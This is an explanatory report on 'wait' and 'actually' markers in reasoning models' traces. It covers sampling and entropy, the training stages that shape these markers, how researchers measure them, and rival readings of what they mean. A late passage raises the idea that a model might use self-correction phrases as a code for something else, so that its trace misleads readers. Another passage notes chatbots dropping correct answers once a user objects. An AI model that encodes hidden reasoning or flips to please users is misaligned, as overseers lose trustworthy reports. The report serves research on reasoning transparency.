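# "Wait" and "actually" in language model reasoning: what sudden self-corrections show about deliberation

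## How a reasoning model produces its text

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their working at length before they answer a question. These are called reasoning models, and the written working is called a reasoning trace. Words like "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "alternatively" often appear in traces, usually where the model goes back to check something or tries another method. This report calls such words and phrases markers, and it calls an actual change of approach or answer a pivot. A trace can contain either one without the other.

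The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which prints part of a trace by a model that was still in training. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation, x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Soon after, the trace reads: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then starts over from the original equation.

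The algebra that DeepSeek printed before the interruption is correct, although the interruption reads like somebody noticing a mistake. The fresh start begins by squaring both sides, just as the first attempt did. Squaring can introduce false solutions, so there was still something to check, but the excerpt stops before the model reaches an answer. Because of how these models generate text, reading the trace can't show whether the model's computation had detected a problem at that point or "wait" was simply a likely thing to write there.

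### One token at a time

A model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a score for each of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

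At a paragraph break in a trace, several continuations usually make sense. "So" and "Therefore" would carry the argument forward, and "Wait" would interrupt it. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only four words were possible, with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Confident case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| So | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Therefore | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Wait | 0.01 | 0.20 |
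| Alternatively | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Entropy, in the bottom row, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is defined as H = −Σ p log p, the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign flipped. With natural logarithms, "So" contributes 0.03 in the confident case and the other three words contribute about 0.046 each, for a total of 0.17. In the uncertain case the four contributions are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 1.28. Entropy for four words ranges from zero, when one word is certain, to 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

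If the software reran the uncertain case a hundred times from the same point, "Wait" would appear about twenty times. In the other eighty runs, after the same text and computation, the model would carry on or turn to an alternative without writing "Wait". In the confident case, "Wait" would still appear about once. Whether it appears is therefore partly chance, because the model's internal state sets only the probability. Once drawn, the word becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything that follows. A model that has learned from text in which objections follow "wait" will then give objections a higher probability, so a "Wait" drawn by chance can still lead to a check.

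The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, which the software divides the scores by before applying softmax. A low temperature favors the leading word, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. In the uncertain case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the probability of "Wait" from 0.20 to 0.13, and raising it to 2 would increase the probability to 0.23. At a temperature close to zero, the software would pick "So" every time.

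Real traces contain long predictable stretches and a few points where several next tokens are plausible. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). They measured the entropy at more than a million positions. It was below 0.01 at about half of them, where the next token was almost certain, and above 0.672 at only a fifth. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions forks. Lowering the temperature only at the forks hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it only at the other positions.

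High entropy is a poor sign that the model is reconsidering. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan the solution occur at high-entropy positions, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Many of the rest are variations in phrasing or calculation. There is also some disagreement about whether "wait" is a high-entropy token. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found "Wait", "But", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" among the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability. The 1% with the highest entropy were mostly items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks.

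Part of this disagreement comes from the different measures. Entropy describes all the options at a position, while probability describes the one token that the software drew. A "Wait" drawn in the confident case above would have both low probability and low entropy. Wang and colleagues also averaged over all occurrences of each word, which hides the difference between a "wait" drawn when several tokens were likely and one drawn when another token was strongly favored. At least some markers seem to be unlikely draws, and a second run from the same point would usually not repeat them.

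### Trace and answer

A reasoning model writes its trace and then its answer, with markers that let software separate the two. DeepSeek's training template put each part inside its own pair of tags. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write the trace to a channel named "analysis" and the answer to one named "final". The same model produces both parts by sampling tokens in the same way. The trace is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so the trace can affect the answer, though any given sentence in it may not.

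Researchers often call traces "thoughts". Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) use the word throughout *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, their study of DeepSeek's model, but note on the first page that they do not assume any likeness to human thoughts. They treat "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written. This is a claim about the text and does not establish what computation produced it.

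### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities, usually in three stages. In the first, text prediction, the training procedure goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters at each position so that the token that came next becomes a little more likely. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. The base model for DeepSeek-R1 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

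The next stage is imitation, which applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of good responses. If these are ordinary answers, the result is an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests without writing long traces. If they include traces, the model learns to write similar ones. Developers often take the traces from a stronger model, which is called distillation. DeepSeek made several smaller models by distilling R1. Imitation raises the probability of whatever the examples contain. If an example has "Wait" at the start of its fifth paragraph, training makes "Wait" more likely in such places, whether or not the word affected the reasoning in the original.

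The third stage is reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known solution, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so if 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is +1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

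That one score applies to the whole attempt, so a "Wait" in the third paragraph gets the same credit as the line of algebra that produced the answer. Over many problems, this tends to make the word more common if attempts that contain it succeed more often than the others in their group. The reward is the same whether those attempts succeed because the check after "Wait" catches errors or because the word appears alongside something else that helps, such as longer working.

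Some rewards do depend on the trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that wrote "Wait, wait. Wait", also earned a reward for putting its trace inside the right tags. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In the last stage of training, a safety model also scored the whole response, including the trace. None of these rewards was specifically for using markers such as "wait".

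The order of the stages varies too. R1-Zero went from the base model to reinforcement learning with no imitation stage. DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand example traces in a conversational style, some of them written by R1-Zero and corrected by people, and then used reinforcement learning. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 others, and then restarted from the base model, training it on all of them before a final round of reinforcement learning. A verbal habit in R1 could have started or grown stronger at any of these stages.

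### The researchers' tools

The easiest way to study markers is to count keywords with a script that searches the traces for "wait", "hmm" and similar words. The script will also count the "wait" in a word problem about passengers who wait for a train, and it will miss a change of method that has no marker.

Researchers can also use a second model as a judge, asking it to label the places in a trace where the approach or the answer changes. This catches changes that the text doesn't announce, but it also introduces the judge's errors. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training models that handle both images and text, combines a word list with a judge. A GPT model vetted candidate words for their relevance to reasoning, and the researchers counted a vetted word only where its entropy was in the top 5% of the batch. The list contains "therefore" and "thus" as well as "but" and "however", so the count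 includes ordinary steps forward along with reversals.

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information such as the likely answer from these activations. If the probe's output shifts around a "wait", the activations have changed along with the text. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses.

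Steering gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. Researchers add a direction associated with, for example, self-checking to the model's activations as it writes, then see how its text and answers change.

Forced answering cuts a trace short and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at every step shows which answer the model would have given at each point. The commitment boundary is the step at which the forced answer switches to the final answer and stays there. If a "wait" comes after that boundary, the checking that follows did not change the result.

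### What outsiders can see

Most of these methods need the full trace, and probes and steering also need the model's parameters, so nearly all the evidence on markers comes from open-weight models. OpenAI withheld the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, and as of December 2026 the largest American laboratories still withhold theirs.

OpenAI does not expose the raw trace of its current models but offers a summary on request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, so outsiders cannot calculate the entropy either. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. A different model writes summaries, and the newest Claude models omit these unless the developer asks for them. Google also returns only summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning, and xAI's *Model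 Capabilities* describes reasoning content that is returned encrypted. By contrast, DeepSeek's own service returns the trace in a separate field beside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

One reason the laboratories give is distillation, since a rival could train a model on the traces. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* cites this to explain why users of its newest models cannot edit the conversation around a block of reasoning. That rule also prevents some experiments of the kind described above. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) warns that a raw trace may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. The company advises showing end users a summary even for gpt-oss, where anyone running the model can read the trace.

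Summaries are easy to mistake for traces. OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France is in the first person and includes the words "I'm looking at a straightforward question". A summarizer may add a "wait" that isn't in the trace, or leave out many interruptions that are. Open models also aren't a reliable guide to closed ones, or even to each other. When Marjanović and colleagues compared three open-weight models on mathematics problems, Qwen3 reasoned much as DeepSeek-R1 did, but gpt-oss followed a very different pattern.

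## What the markers look like and how they differ from earlier models' text

The word "wait" can introduce a new method or a sentence that only repeats the one before it, so a reader has to look at the text that follows to tell what the marker did. Six kinds of continuation cover most cases. The first example in the table is R1-Zero's "aha moment" from the square-root equation. The others come from DeepSeek-R1. Marjanović and colleagues printed the traces about a seating plan and a robe, and *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains those about a chemistry problem and the rewriting of a sentence.

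| What follows | Example | Effect on the working |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | "That's an aha moment I can flag here." | The model goes back to the original equation |
| Retreat to an earlier step | "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." | The model corrects one premise about a compound |
| New alternative | "Alternatively, another way to think about it: fix one person's position" | A second method begins |
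| Re-check of a finished result | "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here." | The model repeats the sum and gets the same total |
| Sudden realisation | "Wait, that's not a word." | The model rejects a candidate word |
| No change | "Hmm, let me try to figure this out step by step." | None, since the working has not begun |

These kinds overlap. "Sudden realisation" in particular describes what triggered the marker, and a realisation can lead to a restart, a retreat or nothing. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) classifies the trigger separately. Its judge model labels a self-correction reactive if evidence prompted it and proactive if only suspicion did. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "But wait, this seems different from the previous answer of 720", the correction is reactive, because two numbers visible in the trace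 disagree. "Let me make sure I'm not making a mistake" is proactive. Nothing in the text has gone wrong, so a reader can't tell whether the phrase is a sensible precaution or a habit.

### One trace, stage by stage

Marjanović and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's traces by hand and found that most follow the same plan. The model defines the problem, works through it once to a first answer, reconsiders that answer one or more times, and settles on a final answer. They call the first full pass the bloom cycle and each later pass a reconstruction cycle. They then had GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, label 400 traces from four kinds of task, and inspected its labels.

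Their annotated example is a grade-school problem. A robe needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and "half that much" white fiber, and the model has to work out how many bolts that is in total. The trace follows.

1. The model restates the problem and ends with its goal, the total for both colors. It has already written one "Hmm", with nothing yet to reconsider.
2. In the bloom cycle it takes half of 2 to get 1, adds the two amounts and reaches 3. Partway through comes a second "Hmm" and the question "half that much of what?", which the next sentence answers.
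3. "Wait" opens the first reconstruction cycle. The model rereads the phrase "half that much", again takes it to refer to the blue fiber, and gets 3.
4. "But, hold on, let me think again" opens another. The model asks whether the phrase could mean half of something else, rereads the problem, writes a third "Hmm", finds no other reading and gets 3.
5. "Alternatively" introduces the idea that the white fiber is half of the total. This would change the answer: blue would be the other half, and the robe would take 4 bolts. The model doesn't work that out. It rejects the reading because of the sentence's grammar, and gets 3.
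6. "I think I'm confident now" marks the final decision.

The model had the right answer at the end of the bloom cycle, and each later cycle returned to the same assumption. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination. The visible answer after the trace sets out the sum in three numbered lines without markers. The same model therefore writes both halting and smooth text in a single response.

A harder problem produces more variety. The task is to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them insist on sitting together and rotations of a seating count as the same. DeepSeek-R1 first treats the three friends as a block. Six units can sit around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, giving the correct answer, 720. The trace then tries fixing the seat of one friend, Pierre, and gets 2 × 120 = 240. That figure covers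 only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. Putting him at the left or right end adds 240 each time and brings the total back to 720, but the trace leaves out those cases. By the thirteenth cycle, it has arrived at 240 again and raises the question of which answer is correct. In the eighteenth, it starts on a formula and drops it with "Wait, perhaps not," and in the twentieth it gets 480.

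Marjanović and colleagues distinguish three sorts of reconstruction. In a "rebloom", the model follows a new breakdown of the problem through to an answer. In rumination, it returns to an old breakdown, and in an abandonment, it drops a new idea without following it through. All three can begin with "wait" or "alternatively". The seating trace also shows that a genuine change of method can make things worse, since both reblooms the paper prints lead away from a correct answer.

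Across the 400 traces, the bloom cycle was usually the longest. Later cycles tended to get shorter, with an occasional long one. Defining the problem and settling on an answer took about the same space in every kind of task, so most of the difference in length came from the reconstruction cycles. On harder mathematics problems, the model repeated itself word for word more. Marjanović and colleagues doubt that the model's statements of confidence track its progress the way a person's self-monitoring does, because it keeps re-examining points it has just declared settled.

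### Text that only ran forward

Earlier models also wrote out their working. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when a prompt showed worked examples or asked for reasoning "step by step". The models usually didn't return to earlier steps, so an early mistake carried through to the end. To correct for this, Marjanović and colleagues recount, some researchers added a separate verification step, while others had the model solve the problem several times and looked for the answer on which the runs agreed. DeepSeek-R1's reconstruction cycles resemble those repeated runs, but they occur in a single text, where the model can read its earlier attempts, so the attempts aren't independent.

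Instruction-tuned models kept the forward style. Marjanović and colleagues gave the same simple mathematics problem to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o followed one approach and didn't verify the result, while R1 checked its answer in several ways. Kim and colleagues discuss a chemistry problem that requires working out the structure of a product after several reactions. DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model built on the same base model as R1, lists its steps without questioning any of them and wrongly concludes that "8 is a reasonable estimate". It hedges by calling the answer an estimate but does no further work on it.

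When chatbots of that generation corrected themselves, it was typically because a user had objected. They usually apologized and then gave a different answer, sometimes replacing a correct one. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models often could not reliably correct their reasoning without an outside signal, and could do worse when asked to revise without one. An apology after "that's wrong" is weak evidence that a model has found a mistake, because the complaint is already part of its input and makes an apology likely. A reasoning model writes the complaint itself, so the question becomes what made the complaint likely.

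### Reasoning models against their siblings

A few chosen traces aren't enough to establish how general the contrast is. Kim and colleagues ran six models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They mainly compared DeepSeek-R1 with the related DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with the related instruction-tuned model Qwen-2.5-32B. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judge and counted four "conversational behaviours" in each trace. The closest to the markers is conflict of perspectives, for which the judge's examples included "Wait, that can't be right" and "No, actually". The other three are perspective shift (moving to another idea or approach), question-answering (posing a question and then answering it) and reconciliation (combining conflicting views).

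Longer texts have more room for all of these, so Kim and colleagues adjusted for length with a regression:

Y = β · model + γ · log(length) + μ + constant + error

Y is 1 if a trace shows the behavior more than once and 0 otherwise. Length is in words, and μ is a separate term for each problem, which removes differences in difficulty and subject. The coefficient β is the gap between two models on the same problem at the same trace length. The table gives β in percentage points, and its last row covers "negative roles", the study's term for expressions of disagreement, antagonism or tension.

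| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | no coefficient in the main text | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |
| Negative roles | 16.2 | 45.0 |

The instruction-tuned models had low rates at every size from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the gap. The behaviors also became more common as problems got harder, with many appearing on graduate-level science questions and very few on simple true-or-false logic.

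The adjustment for length could err in either direction. If few DeepSeek-V3 traces are as long as a typical R1 trace, the comparison at equal length depends on the regression's assumed straight-line relation to log(length). Re-checking also lengthens a trace, so holding length fixed may remove part of the difference being measured. The judge agreed well with a human rater on conflicts (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on question-answering (0.63). Even so, gaps of 20 to 40 points are too large to dismiss as an effect of length, and they establish a difference in the text. Kim and colleagues argue from further evidence, including a steering experiment, that this difference also helps the models reason.

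### Markers in visible answers

Self-correction also appears in the answer shown to the user, so readers can observe it even in closed models, whose reasoning traces are hidden. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested 25 models that can run with reasoning on or off, using 2,415 questions about images. A judge model looked only at the visible answer and flagged "chain-of-thought leakage", which covers self-correction, draft analysis and other signs of unfinished working.

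With reasoning off, it flagged 47% of answers from the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6, compared with 19% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3% from GPT-5.5, which are both closed models. With reasoning on, the rates fell to 0.1%, 1.9% and zero, respectively. The researchers picked questions likely to provoke such failures, so everyday rates should be lower, and the label covers much more than "wait". Still, the pattern suggests that some models work through the problem in their answer when they can't do so separately beforehand.

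Training can increase this leakage. The same team trained two small Qwen models with their reasoning mode off, rewarding only correct answers. The share of answers with leakage rose from 26% to 34% in one model and from 23% to 32% in the other.

In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found another way that reasoning can end up in the answer. To save computing time, some software cuts a trace short by inserting the tag that normally closes it. One method has the model try an answer whenever it writes "Wait" and closes the trace if the model is confident enough in that answer. Another has it try at fixed intervals and closes the trace once the answers agree. The model should then write its final answer, but sometimes it keeps reasoning and later produces a second closing tag itself. With the confidence method, this happened on 34% of problems for QwQ-32B and 16%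 for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For two other open-weight models, the rate was about 2% or less.

On one mathematics set, the distilled model never resumed reasoning after closing the trace itself. It resumed most often, in about 40% of cases, when the software had removed at least nine-tenths of the trace. On AIME contest problems, the resumed reasoning had a median of 22 uses of "Wait", and the text after the second tag had a median of zero. The markers evidently accompany unfinished reasoning, wherever it occurs in the response.

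Koh and colleagues suppressed most of the resumed reasoning by making the model attend more strongly to the inserted tag. Accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on the 99 mathematics problems where reasoning had resumed. At least some of the resumed reasoning seems to have been useful, although the same change slightly raised accuracy on the other 401 problems.

The best-known visible self-corrections come from requests for a seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has none, but in 2025 users found that asking ChatGPT for one could produce a long string of wrong animals and retractions. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes an answer in which the model went through dozens of emoji before settling on a dragon. At one point it offered a unicorn and continued "No—hold on". According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI did not respond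 this way.

Theia Vogel's analysis, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models treat the emoji as real because many people in their training data do, or because so many other sea animals have one. Brian Huang's explanation of the next step, reproduced in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, is that a model writes an emoji by building an internal vector close to that of the token it needs. Here it combines "seahorse" with "emoji", but no such token exists, so the output layer picks another one. The text now shows the wrong animal right after saying a seahorse would follow, so "No" becomes a likely continuation. The model can't delete what it has written, and a second try fails in the same way. ChatGPT's parameters are closed, so outsiders can't confirm that this happens inside it.

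In this account, the model's own visible mistake is enough to prompt the correction, and experiments in another setting support this. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that sometimes stopped mid-answer and started again when researchers had steered them off topic. Off-topic text placed in the answer was enough to trigger a restart.

### Corrections that revise nothing

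Chatbots often write what looks like a self-correction but corrects nothing. Boggia's example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Nothing earlier in the text was presented as a course, so the second sentence withdraws nothing the reader had relied on. The classical name for this figure is epanorthosis, a return to one's own words to strengthen, soften or retract them. Cicero used it against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Quintilian noted that pretended second thoughts make a speech seem unprepared and the speaker seem less calculating to a judge. An orator's "or rather" can be purely for effect, which is one reason to be careful when interpreting a model's "wait".

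The two habits also occur in different places. Boggia counted "not X but Y" and similar phrases in human prose and in text from three Claude models. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words and human orators 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The samples were small, and neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a much larger ratio for a broader category, from a study by Druck and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing" in web articles at about 12 times the human rate. That category includes "rather than" and "does not", which often state a plain and useful contrast.

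A practical way to tell a self-correction from a rhetorical contrast is to check whether the rejected claim appeared earlier in the text. "Wait, that's not right, let me recompute" refers to a result already in the text, and the recomputation may replace it. In "not X but Y", X usually appears only to be denied. A script that searches for "actually" or "rather" will count both.

### How the definition changes the count

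Four accurate counts of the robe trace give different results because each uses a different rule. A search for "wait" finds one marker. A search for a longer list that includes "hmm", "hold on" and "alternatively" finds six. Counting re-checks gives three, and counting changed answers gives zero.

Counts of self-correction markers are also hard to compare between models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), which tests how well models follow paths in images, reports the average number of markers per trace. It uses a separate word list for each model because models phrase self-corrections differently. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, it has to apply the lists to summaries of the reasoning. A higher count for one model could reflect more self-correction, a broader word list or a summarizer that keeps more of the original wording.

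Rules that require a change of strategy give much lower figures. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted a shift only if the trace contained a cue phrase and a judge found that the approach had changed. They recorded "no shift" whenever the judge was unsure. About 6% of their traces qualified. They defined an "aha moment" more narrowly: the model must have failed the problem at every earlier training checkpoint, shifts must have been rare at those checkpoints, and traces with a shift must now be right more often than the model's traces overall. Almost nothing met all three conditions.

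Kim and colleagues define perspective shift more loosely, as any move to a different assumption or viewpoint. By that definition, the gap between QwQ-32B and its instruction-tuned sibling is 38 points, about six times the entire rate that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found. The contrast is partly due to the models, since d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied small Qwen and Llama models after at most 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while QwQ-32B is a fully trained reasoning model. The selection of traces also matters, because *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* looks for self-corrections only in solutions that reached the right answer, which excludes any that led to a wrong one.

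## The three main readings of the markers

Counting markers doesn't explain why the model wrote them. Some researchers think a marker introduces real reconsideration, in which the model has detected a problem and the text after "wait" deals with it. Others think markers are a learned style, which models reproduce because people write that way when they think on paper. Still others think markers are a by-product of training, because rewarding right answers preserves any wording that doesn't make the answers less accurate. These views imply different patterns in when markers appear and what follows them, so experiments can help decide between them.

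### Real reconsideration

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, holds a strong form of this view. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the journalist John Pavlus asked him whether the OpenAI model that had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, had relied on anything outside its own trace, such as proof-checking software. Bubeck answered that people don't reason with such software either: "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would." OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of that trace, so outsiders can't check whether any self-corrections in the original helped the model solve the problem.

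A more general argument is that a language model has to make corrections in the text itself because it can't erase. It can only add tokens, so a wrong line stays in its input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, this person can read the board and add one word. If they noticed a mistake and wrote nothing, they would have to notice it again ten seconds later or else build on it, so writing "wait" next to it would be a sensible precaution.

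Longer solutions have a greater need for corrections. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, each with a 2% chance of error, and a single error ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Now suppose the model checks every step, repairing a share r of the errors but spoiling a share s of the correct steps. If e is the error rate, a step ends up correct with probability (1 − e)(1 − s) + er.

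| What the checks do | A given step ends up right | All 50 steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98% | 36% |
| Repair 80% of errors | 99.6% | 82% |
| Repair 80% of errors and spoil 1% of right steps | 98.6% | 50% |
| Repair 80% of errors and spoil 2% of right steps | 97.6% | 30% |

Checking helps only if er is greater than (1 − e)s. With these numbers, the break-even value of s is 1.6%. Right steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a model that catches most of its mistakes can still become less accurate overall if checking also turns a small share of its right steps into wrong ones.

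Spoiled steps are a realistic worry because Huang and colleagues found that models could do worse when they revised without outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that carry out long tasks, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to self-correct. If so, both e and r in the formula would fall as models improve.

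The calculation also treats every step as equally risky. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticizes a well-known argument of this kind, in which an error rate of 1% per token leaves a 100-token text correct only 37% of the time. The paper objects that models routinely correct themselves partway through, and that most tokens are nearly certain while a few key ones carry the risk. Suppose that 10 of the 50 steps have a 10% chance of error and the other 40 have none, which keeps the average at 2%. With no checks, the chance of success is 35%. Checking all 50 steps, with the same 80% repair rate and 1% spoilage, raises it to 50%. Checking only the 10 risky steps raises it to about 75%, so a model gains much more from writing "wait" at the risky steps than from writing it often.

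Uncorrected errors can also cause further ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this. If the failure rate with a clean history is q, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. With q at 2% and c at 0.02, the failure rate would reach 5.3% by step 50. The paper doesn't estimate c from data, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the effect by putting wrong answers into the earlier turns of a long task. Models then made more mistakes, but Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning traces evidently protected these models somewhat from earlier errors, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the rest of the trace.

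### Learned style

People write "hmm" and "wait a minute" as they work through problems, and language models learn from enormous amounts of such text. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) presented *Position*, whose full title calls on researchers to stop anthropomorphizing "intermediate tokens", at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that traces look like tidy human scratch work because models imitate "cultural routines" in their training data, and that the resemblance tells readers very little. In their view, any passage that makes sense as reasoning may do so by accident, and users shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer.

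Kambhampati and colleagues single out DeepSeek's "aha moment". A person's "aha" can signal a sudden change of inner state. They argue that a model carries no such state from one token to the next, so the computation after "aha" differs from the one before it only because the input is one token longer. This is a good argument against a lasting inner change behind the word. But the model could still recompute evidence of a mistake from the text at each step, and that evidence could make "wait" more likely.

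The group's main experiments use traces that a program can check. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* had solved it, and the resulting path. After training, whether a model's trace was a valid A* search was only loosely related to whether its path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on examples that paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. These models did as well as the originals or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed matched and mismatched records, which suggests that accuracy depended more on the records being consistent than on their being meaningful.

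The group found a similar result when it fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct final answers outperformed those trained on correct traces. In 2024, researchers at New York University had found that even strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace, according to Quanta Magazine.

If the meaning of the traces doesn't matter, something else has to explain why they help. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the model learns to extend its own prompt. Adding certain text to a task's prompt may make the model more likely to solve the task. On this account, training teaches the model to write such text, which need not make sense to a person. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

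This evidence is stronger against treating traces as explanations than against the idea that writing "wait" helps a model. A* records list the places a search has visited, and a network trained only on mazes has never learned what people write after "wait". Researchers on both sides also told Pavlus that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

Studies disagree on whether trace length reflects a problem's difficulty. Some cognitive scientists have found that models write longer traces on the kinds of problem that take people more effort, but Hu objected that the traces could still be "performative scaffolding". *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) responds with a finer comparison of people and models. Carrying digits makes arithmetic more demanding for both, and changing a problem's format weakens this effect in similar ways. The match improves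 in larger models, which is hard to explain if traces are only a performance. Kambhampati and colleagues, however, report that trace length was unrelated to difficulty in a transformer trained on complicated mazes, which often wrote extremely long traces for mazes with no walls at all.

The most direct reply to the learned-style view accepts that models imitate people. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be "purely behavioral". People often learn a skill by copying others and use it successfully without understanding the principles. Similarly, a model that imitates someone thinking aloud can test an idea, use its own output and correct itself. Kempt and Lavie concede that this reasoning is brittle because one wrong step can carry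 through to the answer.

Their definition is broad enough to make the conclusion easy to reach. Even so, a word's origin doesn't settle what it does. The Kambhampati group itself found that human readers rated DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces the hardest to interpret, yet those traces were the best for training a smaller model.

Levy and colleagues explain how text can be useful without being an explanation. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can calculate each one from those before it. It needs the first five to get 42, but that list doesn't explain how it does the calculation. The program could also add 10 to every number it stored and subtract 10 whenever it used one, which would work just as well but mislead anyone reading the list. Levy and colleagues suggest that a model might likewise use "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something else.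 They haven't shown that this happens, but if it does, a marker could be both effective and misleading.

### By-product of training

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can preserve words that contribute nothing, because it scores each attempt as a whole. In the earlier example of 16 attempts, each of the 4 right ones scores +1.73 and each of the 12 wrong ones scores −0.58. Suppose 8 attempts contain "wait" and the word has no effect on success. On average, 2 of those 8 will be right and 6 wrong, so their scores cancel out and training doesn't make the word less likely. If 3 of the 8 happen to be right, the scores add up to +2.3 and training makes "wait" more likely by chance.

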